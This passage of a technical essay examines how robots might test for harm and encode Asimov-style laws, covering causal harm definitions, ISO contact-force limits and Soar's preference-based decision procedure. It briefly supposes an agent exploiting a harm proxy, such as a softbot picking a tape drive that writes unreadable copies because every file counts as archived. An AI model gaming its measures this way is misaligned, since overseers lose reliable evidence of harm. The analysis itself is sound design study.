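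Alice would not violate Weld and Etzioni's constraints in either case, because Bob had no clubs at the start and so she made no protected condition false. Comparing outcomes with the starting state can reveal that someone has lost something, but not that they never received what they were owed, unless the designer also adds "the shop keeps its promises" to the list of protected conditions.

The baseline also determines whether omissions count as harm, which matters for the second half of the First Law. If the default action is to do nothing, then a robot that does nothing has caused no harm by definition, even if it watches someone walk into a hole. To make inaction harmful, the designer has to choose a default that already includes a duty to help, and so in effect makes the moral decision before any harm is calculated. Richens and colleagues do this in their medical examples. A doctor who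 should have given treatment 1 but gave nothing has harmed the patient, while a passer-by with no duty of care has only failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default. They don't see this as a defect, because whether an action is harmful, like whether a drug is effective, depends on what it is compared with. That's fair for a researcher who can ask several versions of the question, but a robot in the middle of a task needs one default or a rule for picking one.

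### Harm as a cause of a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead use a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if her utility is below the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative wouldn't have led to something even worse. Their example of the baseline problem is a customer who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

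They work through a case close to robotics, in which a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. It would hit that car within 8 seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the program steers into the safety fence and injures him. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car, and let the default utility be 1.

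The manufacturer's model contains two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing. Bob's injury puts him below the default. To decide what caused the injury, the definition lets an analyst change the action while holding some of the actual facts fixed, such as the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary one. With that fixed, doing nothing leaves Bob unhurt, so his car harmed him. The harm wasn't strict, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash, and the manufacturer can use this to justify the decision.

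Bob's model contains a third option, in which the car alerts him. He says he could then have swerved around the obstacle, and if he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Similarly, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of 0 if the default action is to do nothing and 0.5 if it is to alert Bob. The verdict therefore also depends on which alternatives the designer put in the model. Beckers and colleagues aim to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, not to settle their argument.

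Holding facts fixed deals with a serious flaw in the plain comparison. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees die whether or not the drone attacks, so the plain comparison finds no harm. If one holds fixed the fact that the rebels didn't kill them, the refugees would have lived without the drone's attack, so the attack harmed them. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by ignoring the drone's effect on what the rebels do. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the analyst get the result they want by choosing which effects to ignore.

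Richens and colleagues reply with a case that the causal definition seems to get wrong. A soldier is drowning, and his officer stays on the bank. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had swum out, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead, so no rescue could have succeeded. But the definition lets an analyst hold fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't fire, and in that case a rescue would have saved the soldier. The definition therefore counts the officer as having harmed him. This is worrying for a robot with a duty to intervene, because the robot could count as harming people it had no way of saving.

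The causal definition is also intractable in general, meaning that the work of deciding whether an action caused harm grows unmanageably as the model grows. Beckers and colleagues think this will rarely matter, because the models people use for such questions will have few variables. Richens and colleagues point out that the definition can't handle even their drug example, which has a continuous range of doses. A robot could probably check every possibility when choosing among five destinations, but not when moving freely through a crowd.

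### Limits on contact

Factory engineers need a test that an inspector can carry out with an instrument. Their main reference is ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, whose second part covers complete robot installations. The 2011 edition listed ways for people and robots to share a workspace but did not detail how to limit the force of a collision. ISO/TS 15066, a separate document, added numerical limits for contact in 2016. ISO published a new edition of the second part in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the new edition kept the contact limits unchanged. The edition also requires the company installing a robot to measure the forces and pressures of contact. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement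 as completely new.

The limits rest largely on an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find when the pressure became painful. Each body region has its own maximum force and pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high, because tissue tolerates a brief blow better than sustained pressure. The standard thus treats the onset of pain as harm, which is a cautious threshold for a machine that could break bones.

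A robot can't control the force of a collision directly, but it can control its speed beforehand. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the step from one to the other. Treat the moving robot as a mass *M*, the body part as a mass *m* at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring with stiffness *k*. The robot arrives at speed *v*. The force peaks when both masses are moving at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is *Mv*/(*M* + *m*). By then they have lost kinetic energy of

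½ × *Mm*/(*M* + *m*) × *v*²,

and the spring has absorbed it. A spring under force *F* stores energy of *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two amounts equal, with *F* as the force limit, gives the highest permissible speed:

*v* = *F* × √((1/*M* + 1/*m*) / *k*).

ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms. An average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kilograms, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull it back. For the robot, the document uses the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram load counts as 6 kilograms. With an illustrative force limit of 150 newtons and stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, this robot may hit the forearm at about 0.6 metres per second. For a contact of under half a second, doubling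 the force limit doubles the speed.

If the forearm is lying against a table and can't recoil, the safe speed falls by half. Zanella and colleagues note that the standard's formula doesn't cover this case, and they recommend a stricter one wherever the robot could trap someone. They also report that the rule for the robot's mass is often too strict but in some positions not strict enough. The pain data are limited, and according to ISO/TS 15066, revisions are expected as new studies appear.

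Contact area matters as much as speed. When pressure is the limit, doubling the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres doubles the permissible force and speed. A sharp tool has a smaller contact area, which lowers both, so an arm that passed inspection with a rubber gripper could fail with a screwdriver. This helps explain why the 2025 edition drops the idea of a "collaborative robot" and applies "collaborative" only to a particular application, which includes the tool and the task.

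The standard doesn't cover most of the robots for which people have proposed Asimov's laws. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its first part excludes medical robots, service robots that deal with the public and consumer products for the home, among others. The second part also excludes law enforcement and military uses (Standards New Zealand, *ISO 10218-2:2025*, 2025). The limits apply only to what the robot does to people, and Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could meet them trivially by staying switched off.

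### Slow, psychological and indirect harm

The ladder is a hard case for all of these tests. The robot satisfies a contact limit as long as it doesn't bump into the man while handing him the ladder. It also satisfies *Dont-disturb*, because handing over a ladder injures nobody, and the planner ignores the man's climb because it assumes that nothing but the robot's actions will change the world. A counterfactual test at least compares what would happen with and without the robot's help. If the man would otherwise have used the chair, bringing the ladder may make him safer. But the robot has to forecast what he will do in each case, which is much harder than measuring force.

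| Test | Slow harm | Psychological harm | Indirect harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dont-disturb* and *restore* | Missed if it appears after the plan ends | Caught only if a listed condition covers it | Caught only if it is a known effect of the robot's own action |
| Counterfactual and causal definitions | Caught if the model looks far enough ahead | Caught if the utility includes it | Caught if the model includes the chain of causes |
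| Contact limits | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The counterfactual and causal definitions look best in the table because they leave most of the details to the utility function and the causal model. Richens and colleagues quote the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who counts mental discomfort as harm alongside pain, disease, disability and death. A designer can add distress to the utility function in one line, but the robot still has to detect distress and determine whether its own behaviour caused it. By contrast, a factory arm that swings towards a worker's face all day and always stops in time complies with the contact limits, however frightened the worker is. Those limits also apply to each collision separately, so they don't account for the cumulative effect of a thousand painless knocks to the same wrist.

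A test for harm also has to account for who is at risk and how many people are. The pain thresholds come from healthy adults, so the limits may be too high for a child or a frail patient. Beckers and colleagues argue that when an action puts many people at risk, it isn't always appropriate to multiply each person's harm by its probability and add up the results.

### Stand-ins for harm

In practice, a robot tests for a *harm proxy*, a measurable quantity or label that stands in for harm. Examples include a force reading and a record that a file is on tape. Researchers have also used the distance between a person and a hole, an X that marks a dangerous place, and a language model's judgement of a described situation. Any of these can miss harm or indicate harm where there is none. If the tape is blank, deleting the file destroys it despite the record. A robot that helps a patient through painful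 exercises may exceed a pain threshold while doing what the patient needs.

A proxy may also fail outside the conditions in which someone checked it, as the change from gripper to screwdriver shows. Choosing actions by the proxy can make this worse, because the robot compares many options and is likely to pick one that scores well only because the proxy fails there, if such an option exists. A softbot that needs to free disk space quickly might choose a fast tape drive that writes unreadable copies, since every file on it counts as archived.

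If nobody has marked a danger such as a hole in the floor, walking someone across it and walking them around it both score zero for harm. The routes tie on the First Law, so under strict ranking the robot applies the Second Law and takes whichever route the user ordered.

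## How Soar chooses an action, and where a law can be encoded

In Soar, a designer encodes the ranked laws and the proxy for harm as if–then rules. These rules add facts and recommendations, and a procedure that is the same in every Soar agent uses the recommendations to select one action. A law can be a rule that recommends against harmful actions, but whether it prevails depends on the kind of recommendation it makes and on when the procedure considers that kind.

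### The decision cycle

Soar's *working memory* holds the agent's current perceptions, inferences and goals as three-part facts, such as "drink D1, sweetness, high". A separate long-term memory contains the rules. A rule fires whenever working memory matches all its conditions.

An *operator* is a candidate action or reasoning step, such as serving a drink or looking up the user's illnesses. Soar selects and carries out operators in a repeating cycle, which the current Soar manual divides into five phases:

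1. *Input.* New data from the sensors enter working memory.
2. *Proposal.* Rules draw inferences, propose operators and evaluate the proposals. Laird calls this phase elaboration.
3. *Decision.* The fixed procedure selects one operator.
4. *Application.* Rules that match the selected operator carry it out, for example by writing a motor command into working memory.
5. *Output.* Soar sends the commands to the robot's motors.

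In the proposal phase, all matching rules fire in parallel. Their results may cause other rules to match, so rules keep firing in waves until nothing new matches. The decision phase begins only after that. Laird contrasts this with systems that fire only one rule per cycle. In such a system, a rule that serves drinks could fire before the rule that contains the First Law. In Soar, the First Law's rule can fire two waves after the proposal to serve and still affect the decision.

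Information from outside the agent can still come too late. If a separate simulator takes two seconds to estimate harm, the estimate arrives in a later input phase, when Soar may already have selected the operator. Soar rechecks its evaluations during application and drops an operator as soon as another choice would win. However, anything an application rule has written to working memory, including a motor command, stays there until another rule removes it. A late warning can therefore stop a robot that is pouring a drink only if the designer also wrote a rule that cancels the command. Proposing the operator only after the estimate arrives is safer.

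### Preferences and their order

A rule evaluates an operator by creating a *preference*. An *acceptable* preference makes the operator a candidate. *Prohibit* and *reject* exclude a candidate, and *require* means the agent must select the operator. *Better* and *worse* compare two operators, while *best* and *worst* rate one operator against all the others. *Indifferent* means the choice doesn't matter, and a *numeric* preference adds a number to help choose between otherwise equal operators.

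The decision procedure goes through these types in eight steps. When it can't settle on an operator, an *impasse* arises.

| Step | What the procedure does |
|---|---|
| 1. Require | Selects an operator with a require preference, if there is exactly one and it has no prohibit preference. Any other combination involving "require" causes a constraint-failure impasse. |
| 2. Acceptable | Lists all operators with an acceptable preference. |
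| 3. Prohibit | Removes operators with a prohibit preference. |
| 4. Reject | Removes operators with a reject preference. If one operator is left, it wins. If none is left, a no-change impasse arises. |
| 5. Better and worse | Removes every operator that is worse than another candidate. If one is left, it wins. If none is left, a conflict impasse arises. |
| 6. Best | Keeps only the "best" operators, if there are any. |
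| 7. Worst | Removes the "worst" operators, unless all the remaining ones are "worst". If one operator is left after steps 6 and 7, it wins. |
| 8. Indifferent | Chooses among the remaining operators if they are all mutually indifferent. Otherwise, a tie impasse arises. |

The order of these steps is a kind of ranking, and it can override the designer's. Suppose the designer writes the First Law as a reject preference and each order from the user as a require preference. The procedure selects the required operator in step 1, before it reaches any reject preference, so the robot obeys a harmful order. The 2012 source code of Soar's decision procedure works the same way. When it finds a single required operator, it checks only whether a rule has also prohibited that operator.

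"Best" can mislead in a similar way. If one rule marks the safest option as best and another marks the obedient option as better than the safe one, step 5 removes the safe option before "best" has any effect. The manual acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, but explains that a direct comparison of two operators contains more information than a rating of one.

Rules can test which operators are acceptable, because Soar copies acceptable preferences into working memory, but they can't test any other preference. A rule for the Second Law therefore can't check whether the First Law has already prohibited an operator. It has to test the underlying facts, such as a predicted harm score.

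### The drink order with symbolic preferences

The sweet drink ordered by a user with diabetes, which had a harm score of 0.05, makes a convenient test. Here is one way to write the first two laws in simplified pseudocode:

```
propose-serve
  IF    the user has ordered drink D
  THEN  SERVE(D) is acceptable

propose-refuse
  IF    the user has ordered drink D
  THEN  REFUSE(D) is acceptable

predict-harm
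  IF    SERVE(D) is acceptable, D is sweet
        and the user has diabetes
  THEN  SERVE(D) has a harm score of 0.05

first-law
  IF    an acceptable operator has a harm score above 0
  THEN  prohibit that operator

second-law
  IF    SERVE(D) and REFUSE(D) are acceptable
  THEN  SERVE(D) is better than REFUSE(D)
```

When the order enters working memory, the two proposal rules fire together. In the next wave, *predict-harm* adds the score, and *second-law* marks serving as better than refusing. In the third wave, *first-law* prohibits serving. No further rule matches, so the decision phase begins. Step 1 finds no require preference, step 2 lists both operators and step 3 removes SERVE. REFUSE is the only candidate left after step 4, so Soar selects it without using the better preference. If the user didn't have diabetes, nothing would prohibit SERVE, and step 5 would remove REFUSE instead.

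This version follows the strict ranking as long as at least one option is harmless. If the user would also be harmed by having no drink, *first-law* prohibits both operators and a no-change impasse arises. A strict ranking would choose the less harmful option, but a prohibition applies equally to a harm score of 0.01 and a harm score of 1.

Better preferences can reproduce the full ranking:

```
first-law
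  IF    A has a lower harm score than B
  THEN  A is better than B

second-law
  IF    A and B have equal harm scores
        and A has a lower disobedience score than B
  THEN  A is better than B

third-law
  IF    A and B have equal harm and disobedience scores
        and A does less damage to the robot than B
  THEN  A is better than B

no-difference
  IF    A and B have equal scores on all three laws
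  THEN  A and B are indifferent
```

These rules need every operator to have a score on every law, even if that score is zero. The robot now refuses because refusing does less harm than serving, and *second-law* doesn't fire because the harm scores differ. If both options did harm, the robot would choose the less harmful one.

The first law outranks the second only because *second-law* contains the phrase "equal harm scores". Without it, *first-law* would make refusing better than serving and *second-law* would make serving better than refusing, causing a conflict impasse. Soar has no setting that gives one rule's better preferences priority over another's, so each lower law has to contain the condition that the higher laws leave the options tied. A designer who inserts a new law at the top has to edit every law below it.

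The last rule also has to cover every pair of operators. If A is indifferent to B and B is indifferent to C, Soar doesn't infer that A is indifferent to C.

### The drink order with numeric preferences

Weights fit Soar's numeric preferences. Several rules can each attach a number to the same operator, and by default Soar adds the numbers up:

```
first-law
  IF    an acceptable operator has harm score H
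  THEN  add −100 × H to its value

second-law
  IF    an acceptable operator has disobedience score D
  THEN  add −10 × D to its value

third-law
  IF    an acceptable operator has damage score S
  THEN  add −1 × S to its value
```

SERVE gets −5 and REFUSE gets −10. With no prohibit, better or best preferences, both reach step 8, where a numeric preference also counts as an indifferent preference. Under a weighted sum, the robot would now serve the drink, because −5 is higher than −10.

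According to the help page for *decide*, the command that controls selection, Soar's default policy is "softmax", a random choice with a bias towards higher values, but the choice becomes uniformly random if Soar encounters a value that isn't positive. The policy therefore suits numbers that represent merit, and a designer who enters penalties as negative numbers gets no bias.

Adding a constant to every option makes the values positive but doesn't fix the problem, because the size of the constant affects the robot's choice. In a weighted sum, it wouldn't change how the options rank. According to the 2012 code in Soar's *exploration.h File Reference*, an operator's chance of selection is its value divided by the sum of all the positive values. If the designer adds 11 to both totals, they become 6 and 1, and the robot serves the drink six times out of seven. If the designer adds 111, the largest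 possible penalty, they become 106 and 101, and the robot serves the drink only about 51% of the time.

The help page and the 2012 code also differ on mixed cases. With a constant of 10, the values are 5 and 0. The code ignores the zero and always serves the drink, but the help page describes a coin toss. A designer should test the installed version before relying on either.

Soar offers other policies. *Epsilon-greedy* normally takes the highest value, but with a small probability, 0.1 by default, it picks any candidate at random. *Boltzmann* selection, which is what machine-learning researchers usually mean by softmax, depends on the differences between values and on a "temperature" that makes the choice more random as it rises. The default temperature is 25. The formulas in the 2012 code give these chances of serving the drink:

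| Policy | Values −5 and −10 | Values 6 and 1 | Values 106 and 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar's softmax (default) | 50% | 86% | 51% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 25 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Epsilon-greedy, 0.1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Epsilon-greedy, 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last row implements a weighted sum. Under the others, the agent sometimes chooses the worse option, which helps it learn by trial and error but is alarming if it is meant to follow laws. If the drink would kill the user, with a harm score of 1, the penalties are 100 for serving and 10 for refusing. Adding 111 to the negative penalties gives values of 11 and 101, so under the default policy the robot serves the lethal drink about one time in ten. Larger weights alone don't solve this. The weights 441, 21 and 1 reproduce the strict ranking in theory, but if the designer enters them as negative numbers under the default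 policy, the robot still picks either option with equal probability.

Soar's two other policies, "first" and "last", are predictable but ignore the numbers. The designer must also leave Soar set to add the numbers rather than average them. If serving the drink also caused damage with a penalty of 1, the average of 5 and 1 would be 3, so breaking a second law would make the option look better.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, explains that learning can also change the numbers. When the designer switches it on, Soar adjusts the number in any rule that tests for a proposed operator and does nothing except give it a constant value. If the designer writes the harm penalty as such a rule, with the constant −5, and no other rule of this form matches, the default learning rate moves the number 30 percent of the way towards the sum of the observed reward and a discounted value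 for the next operator. If both of those are zero each time, the penalty shrinks to −3.5 after one serving and to about −0.84 after five. The law weakens because the reward does not reflect harm to the user. The pseudocode above avoids this because its rules calculate the value from a score instead of stating a constant.

Soar uses numeric values only to choose among operators that have survived every earlier step, so no bonus can bring back an operator that a rule has prohibited. Laird presents this as a safety advantage, because a designer can write explicit rules against dangerous actions and leave the remaining choices to learning. A designer can also mix the two encodings, using a prohibition for serious harm and weights for everything else. The prohibition then always takes priority over the weights, much as a higher priority group does over a lower one in a rulebook for automated cars.

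Encoding the same norm differently can change an agent's behaviour. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, studied an agent in a simple domain with hard constraints, which it had to satisfy, and soft ones, which it could satisfy in part. How the agent tried to comply depended on whether they framed its ethical constraints as duties or in terms of utility.

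### When rules contradict each other

A designer who considers orders binding might write the Second Law as a require preference and keep the First Law as a prohibition. The sweet drink would then have both preferences, and step 1 would end in a constraint-failure impasse. Penn State's *What PREFERENCES are*, an older help page for Soar programmers, warns that using "require" and "prohibit" at all is often unwise.

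When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a *substate*, a separate workspace for resolving the impasse. The substate contains a description of what went wrong and a link to the state above. The agent can propose, select and apply operators there as usual, for example to search its memory, simulate an action or ask someone for advice. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of such mechanisms, describes the substate as a child problem whose result returns to the parent.

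Most impasses end when the substate produces a new preference. A constraint failure doesn't, because no additional preference can cancel "require" or "prohibit". The substate must instead change the facts that one of the two rules depends on, since a preference lasts only while the rule that created it matches. If the Second Law's rule has the condition "the user has ordered D *and nothing has overridden the order*", a substate operator can compare the ranks of the two laws and mark the order as overridden. The rule then stops matching, the require preference disappears, and the procedure removes SERVE in step 3 and selects REFUSE. Without the italicised condition, the substate could change only the order itself or the harm score.

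The user may also withdraw the order while the agent is still working on the impasse. The new input removes the require preference directly, and Soar discards the substate.

If the designer has written no rules for the substate, nothing proposes an operator there, so a second impasse arises and Soar creates another substate below the first. Meanwhile the robot starts no new action. This may be harmless when the impasse concerns a drink, but inaction can violate the First Law's duty to prevent harm.

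A conflict between "better" preferences is easier to repair, because the substate can reject one of the operators or require the other. Tversky's cycle, in which every option loses to another, would cause the same kind of impasse, because step 5 would leave no candidates.

Step 5 can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the laws make serving better than refusing and refusing better than serving, while a third rule has proposed that the robot recharge its battery. Step 5 removes serving and refusing, since each is worse than the other. Soar then selects recharging, the only option the laws did not rank. Because there is no impasse, Soar never creates a substate to deal with the contradiction.

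### Looking ahead in a substate

A tie impasse can make the robot predict consequences before it acts. Soar's *Planning and Learning*, an official tutorial, provides ready-made rules for this. Suppose the robot has no rule that compares serving with refusing, but has a model of what sugar does to someone with diabetes. The two operators tie, so Soar creates a substate, where the rules propose evaluating each operator. To evaluate serving, the robot copies the current state, applies SERVE to the copy and rates the result. The rules then convert the ratings into preferences in the original state, such as "refusing is better than serving". The decision procedure selects REFUSE, and the substate disappears.

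The designer can also encode a law in the rule that rates predicted outcomes. This suits laws about consequences, but it can go wrong in several ways. The ready-made rules may make the choice after evaluating only some of the operators. If one operator leads straight to the goal, these rules can mark it as best, so if the rating depends only on whether the user gets the drink, the agent will choose SERVE without testing for harm. The copy of the state also has to be deep enough. If it still points to the original glass, pouring the drink in the simulation changes the agent's record of the real glass, and working memory will show a full glass on a table that is actually empty.

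The look-ahead also doesn't start if the proposals already contain indifferent preferences. The tutorial recommends marking operators as indifferent only when one is known to be no better than another, not when nobody knows which is better. If a programmer marks them as indifferent to keep the agent from getting stuck, the agent chooses at random instead of predicting which operator would cause harm.

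### Laws as learned rules

When a substate produces a result, Soar can save the reasoning as a new rule, or *chunk*. It traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects the facts they tested in the state above. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, with variables in place of specific objects, and the result becomes its action. The look-ahead about the drink yields a rule like this:

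```
learned rule
  IF    SERVE(D) and REFUSE(D) are acceptable,
        D is sweet and the user has diabetes
  THEN  REFUSE(D) is better than SERVE(D)
```

The next time someone with diabetes orders a sweet drink, this rule fires in the proposal phase, so the operators no longer tie and the agent doesn't need the substate. In the require-and-prohibit case, the learned rule would immediately mark a harmful order as overridden.

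The new rule's conditions include only what the reasoning tested, so if the model didn't check the user's blood sugar, the rule doesn't either. If the user asks for juice weeks later when his blood sugar is dangerously low, the conditions match, the rule fires and the robot refuses him the sugar he needs. Even if the designer has since improved the model to check blood sugar, the agent won't consult it, because the learned rule prevents the tie that would have led to the look-ahead.

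Reasoning from the absence of a danger creates a further risk. Suppose the agent checks a list of hazards in a substate, where it would record "hazard found" if it found one, and prefers serving a drink because there is no such record. According to the manual, when Soar summarises a substate, it leaves out tests for the absence of facts that would have existed only inside that substate, so the summary can be too general. The agent could then learn to prefer serving any drink, even a hazardous one. Laird describes a new implementation of chunking whose design ensures that the learned rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate and not too general. If that reasoning includes a bad prediction, however, the learned rule will repeat it.

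The same problem arises when the designer changes the laws. If the order of the laws exists only in the substate's rules, the learned rules don't test it, and they keep applying the old order after the designer changes it. If the designer instead stores the order as facts in the top-level state, and the substate tests those facts, they become conditions of every learned rule that depended on them, so those rules stop matching when the order changes.

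Soar learns nothing from an impasse that outside events remove, as when the user withdraws the order. It also doesn't use chunking when the decisions in the substate rested on numeric preferences, because a random choice might turn out differently next time. An agent that uses numeric preferences to weigh its laws inside a substate therefore has to repeat the deliberation each time.

### What the designer has to supply

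Soar comes with no ethics. According to the manual, the architecture can't solve any problem until someone adds rules, and the names in working memory have no built-in meaning. For example, the blocks in a toy problem could just as well be called "chandeliers". Likewise, a score named "harm" affects the robot only through the rules that test it.

The laws therefore apply only to situations that the rules cover. The rule *predict-harm* covers sugar and diabetes. If a user who takes sedatives orders whisky, no rule assigns a harm score, so *first-law* doesn't match and the robot pours the whisky. The designer can reverse this default by proposing SERVE only after a check has found the drink safe, but the robot will then refuse many harmless orders that nobody wrote a check for. *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2023) describes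 why such gaps are hard to close. Real norms are often poorly defined, they interact and conflict, and it may be unclear which ones apply in a given situation.

Even when the rules cover a danger, a prohibition can stop applying while the danger is still present. If the prohibition depends on the camera seeing a warning label, it lapses when the robot turns its head, because the label is no longer in the input and the rule stops matching. The designer can add an operator that records the sighting in working memory, where it stays. Another rule must then delete the record when the danger has gone.

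Soar carries out a large action, such as the operator "fetch the drink", by splitting it into smaller operators in a substate, and each substate has its own preferences. If a law matches only operators in the top-level state, it will allow "fetch the drink" without checking the step in which the arm swings past the user's face. The designer has to write the law so that it matches operators at every level and can access the relevant facts from there. Other rules can also monitor motor commands, which according to Laird have to pass through the top-level state.

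A person with access to Soar's command line can override these preferences. The command *decide select* makes the decision procedure choose a named operator in the next decision phase, provided that a rule has proposed it. In the drink example, *propose-serve* proposes SERVE before *first-law* prohibits it, so the command would select SERVE despite the prohibition. To prevent this, a designer has to put the First Law into the proposal rule itself, so that SERVE is never proposed when the drink is harmful.

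## Robots and agents built in Soar

In 2017 and 2018, researchers at Dong-A University in Busan, South Korea, published three Soar agents for robots that did not obey every user order. One refused to walk into marked danger. The other two used versions of Asimov's laws to decide how to answer requests in the home.

### A humanoid that refused to walk

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of a Refusable Human-Robot Interaction Task with Humanoid Robot*, used the ROBOTIS-OP2, a small humanoid with a webcam and a loudspeaker. The robot obeyed six spoken commands: stand, down, yes, no, go and stop. It nodded at "yes" and shook its head at "no". After its camera saw an X mark, it refused to "go" and said "Sorry, I cannot do it", but still followed the other commands. It walked again when someone showed it an O mark.

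Soar doesn't control cameras or motors itself, so the group connected it to ROS, the Robot Operating System. ROS is open-source software that lets separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. A node publishes messages on a named topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. The group put the Soar agent inside a node of its own, a "wrapper", and a command then passed through the system like this:

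1. A speech node recognised the command and published its identification number.
2. A vision node compared points in the camera image with stored shapes and published the number of any shape it found.
3. The wrapper placed these numbers in Soar's working memory through Soar Markup Language, a tool for connecting Soar to other software.
4. Soar's rules selected an operator and wrote a command to Soar's output.
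5. The wrapper published the command, and other nodes moved the robot or played the spoken refusal.

Soar therefore received only numbers, not images or sounds. If the vision node mistook an X for an O, the rules could not detect the error.

Four pairs of rules dealt with the camera. In each pair, one rule proposed an operator and the other applied it.

| Case | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
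| 1 | The camera detects an X or a triangle | Disable walking |
| 2 | The camera detects no shape | Keep walking or standing, as before |
| 3 | The camera detects a circle | Walk forward |
| 4 | The last shape was an X or a triangle, and a spoken command would start the robot walking | Keep walking disabled and speak the refusal |

The fourth pair tests the last shape the robot saw, so the robot keeps refusing even if it turns its head and the X leaves its view. The third pair is odder because the O mark, which is supposed to mean that the danger has passed, also starts the robot walking without a new order.

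The robot's designers had decided in advance that an X meant danger and that "go" was the only command to refuse. The robot itself predicted nothing, so it would have obeyed "go" and walked off a table if the table's edge had no X.

The X also doesn't show who is in danger. Dang and colleagues give the example of a robot standing at the edge of a table, where the robot itself is most obviously at risk. Asimov ranks obedience above self-preservation, so that robot would have to obey. Refusing is correct under the laws only if the X stands for danger to a person. Because the X covers both dangers, the rules can't distinguish the First Law from the Third, and the four pairs contain no ranking of the laws.

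According to Dang and colleagues, the robot responded correctly even when people mixed the commands and marks in an arbitrary order. They published a video and the source code but don't report how many trials they ran or how often the robot misheard a command or misread a mark. The demonstration shows that a rule in Soar can block a spoken order on a physical robot, but not how reliably it would do so.

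### Adding up the laws

Dang, Tran and colleagues designed the second agent for home service robots and presented it in *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (2017). The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues describes how it worked. The robot had information about the family members. When one of them made a request, the agent gave each possible action a utility for each of Asimov's laws and chose the action with the highest total. It could obey, refuse, or partly obey by offering an alternative.

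An example with invented numbers shows how much the third option matters. Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks for salty noodles, and the agent scores each action from 0 to 10 by how well it satisfies each law.

| Action | First Law | Second Law | Third Law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the noodles | 3 | 10 | 10 | 23 |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Offer a low-salt version | 9 | 7 | 10 | 26 |

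The agent offers the low-salt version. If there is none in the kitchen, it serves the salty noodles, because serving them scores 23 and refusing scores 20. A robot that ranked the laws strictly would refuse in both cases, since refusing scores highest on the First Law. A weighted sum doesn't automatically preserve Asimov's order.

This is why Tolmeijer and colleagues class the agent as consequentialist, even though it uses a list of laws. They call a machine *deontological* if it checks whether an action fits a rule or duty, and *consequentialist* if it compares how good the outcomes are and picks the best. In the Dong-A agent, breaking a law only lowers a number, and other numbers can make up for it. The phrase "utilitarian ethics theory" in the Dong-A paper's title supports this reading. Tolmeijer and colleagues also class Vanderelst and Winfield's robot, which followed Asimov's laws too,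 as consequentialist, but they class a program for civil aircraft that ranks four ethical principles as deontological. A machine based on Asimov's laws can therefore be either kind, depending on how its program combines them.

Van Dang, Jun and colleagues (2018) described the third agent, also for home service robots, in *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot*. They built it to deliver food and respond to emergencies, particularly for people who are elderly or ill. They wrote new rules for food care and emergencies, with priority values that depended on a family's circumstances, the level of the emergency, or both. They also modified Asimov's laws so that the robot followed a predetermined order when it selected a food or recommended one better suited to the user's health. This description is based on the abstract in the British Library's catalogue.

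The abstract gives neither the values nor the method for combining them, so it is unclear whether they worked as weights, ranks or a mixture. It claims that experiments confirmed the agent's decisions to be "logically and ethically valid" and compliant with both the original and the modified laws. Checking a program against a list of laws is fairly easy, but calling its decisions ethically valid also requires a standard for what the robot ought to have done, and the abstract doesn't name one.

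### Asking caregivers instead

Jong-Wook Kim, who co-wrote all three papers, later worked on a care robot whose ethical settings came from a survey. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe the robot, Dori, which looks like a teddy bear and has a camera and a medication dispenser. Its software includes Soar, a chatbot engine, a database and programs that recognise faces and poses.

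The researchers presented two dilemmas to 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical workers. In one, Mr K, who gets very sleepy whenever he takes his lunchtime medicine, ignores the robot's reminders to take it. Both groups leaned against having the robot stop as soon as he refuses, with average ratings of 3.09 from the care workers and 3.2 from the medical staff on a scale from 1 to 7. They leaned towards having it stop after about three attempts, with averages of 4.82 and 4.8. Kim and colleagues therefore programmed Dori to prompt three times, then stop and send a record to the family and medical staff.

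Asimov's ranking would not produce the rule of three prompts and a report. If missing the medicine harms Mr K, the First Law requires the robot to prevent the harm, and his wish to be left alone comes second, however often he repeats it. If the medicine harms him, the robot should stop prompting him at once. The rule is a compromise that lets the robot act without knowing which is true.

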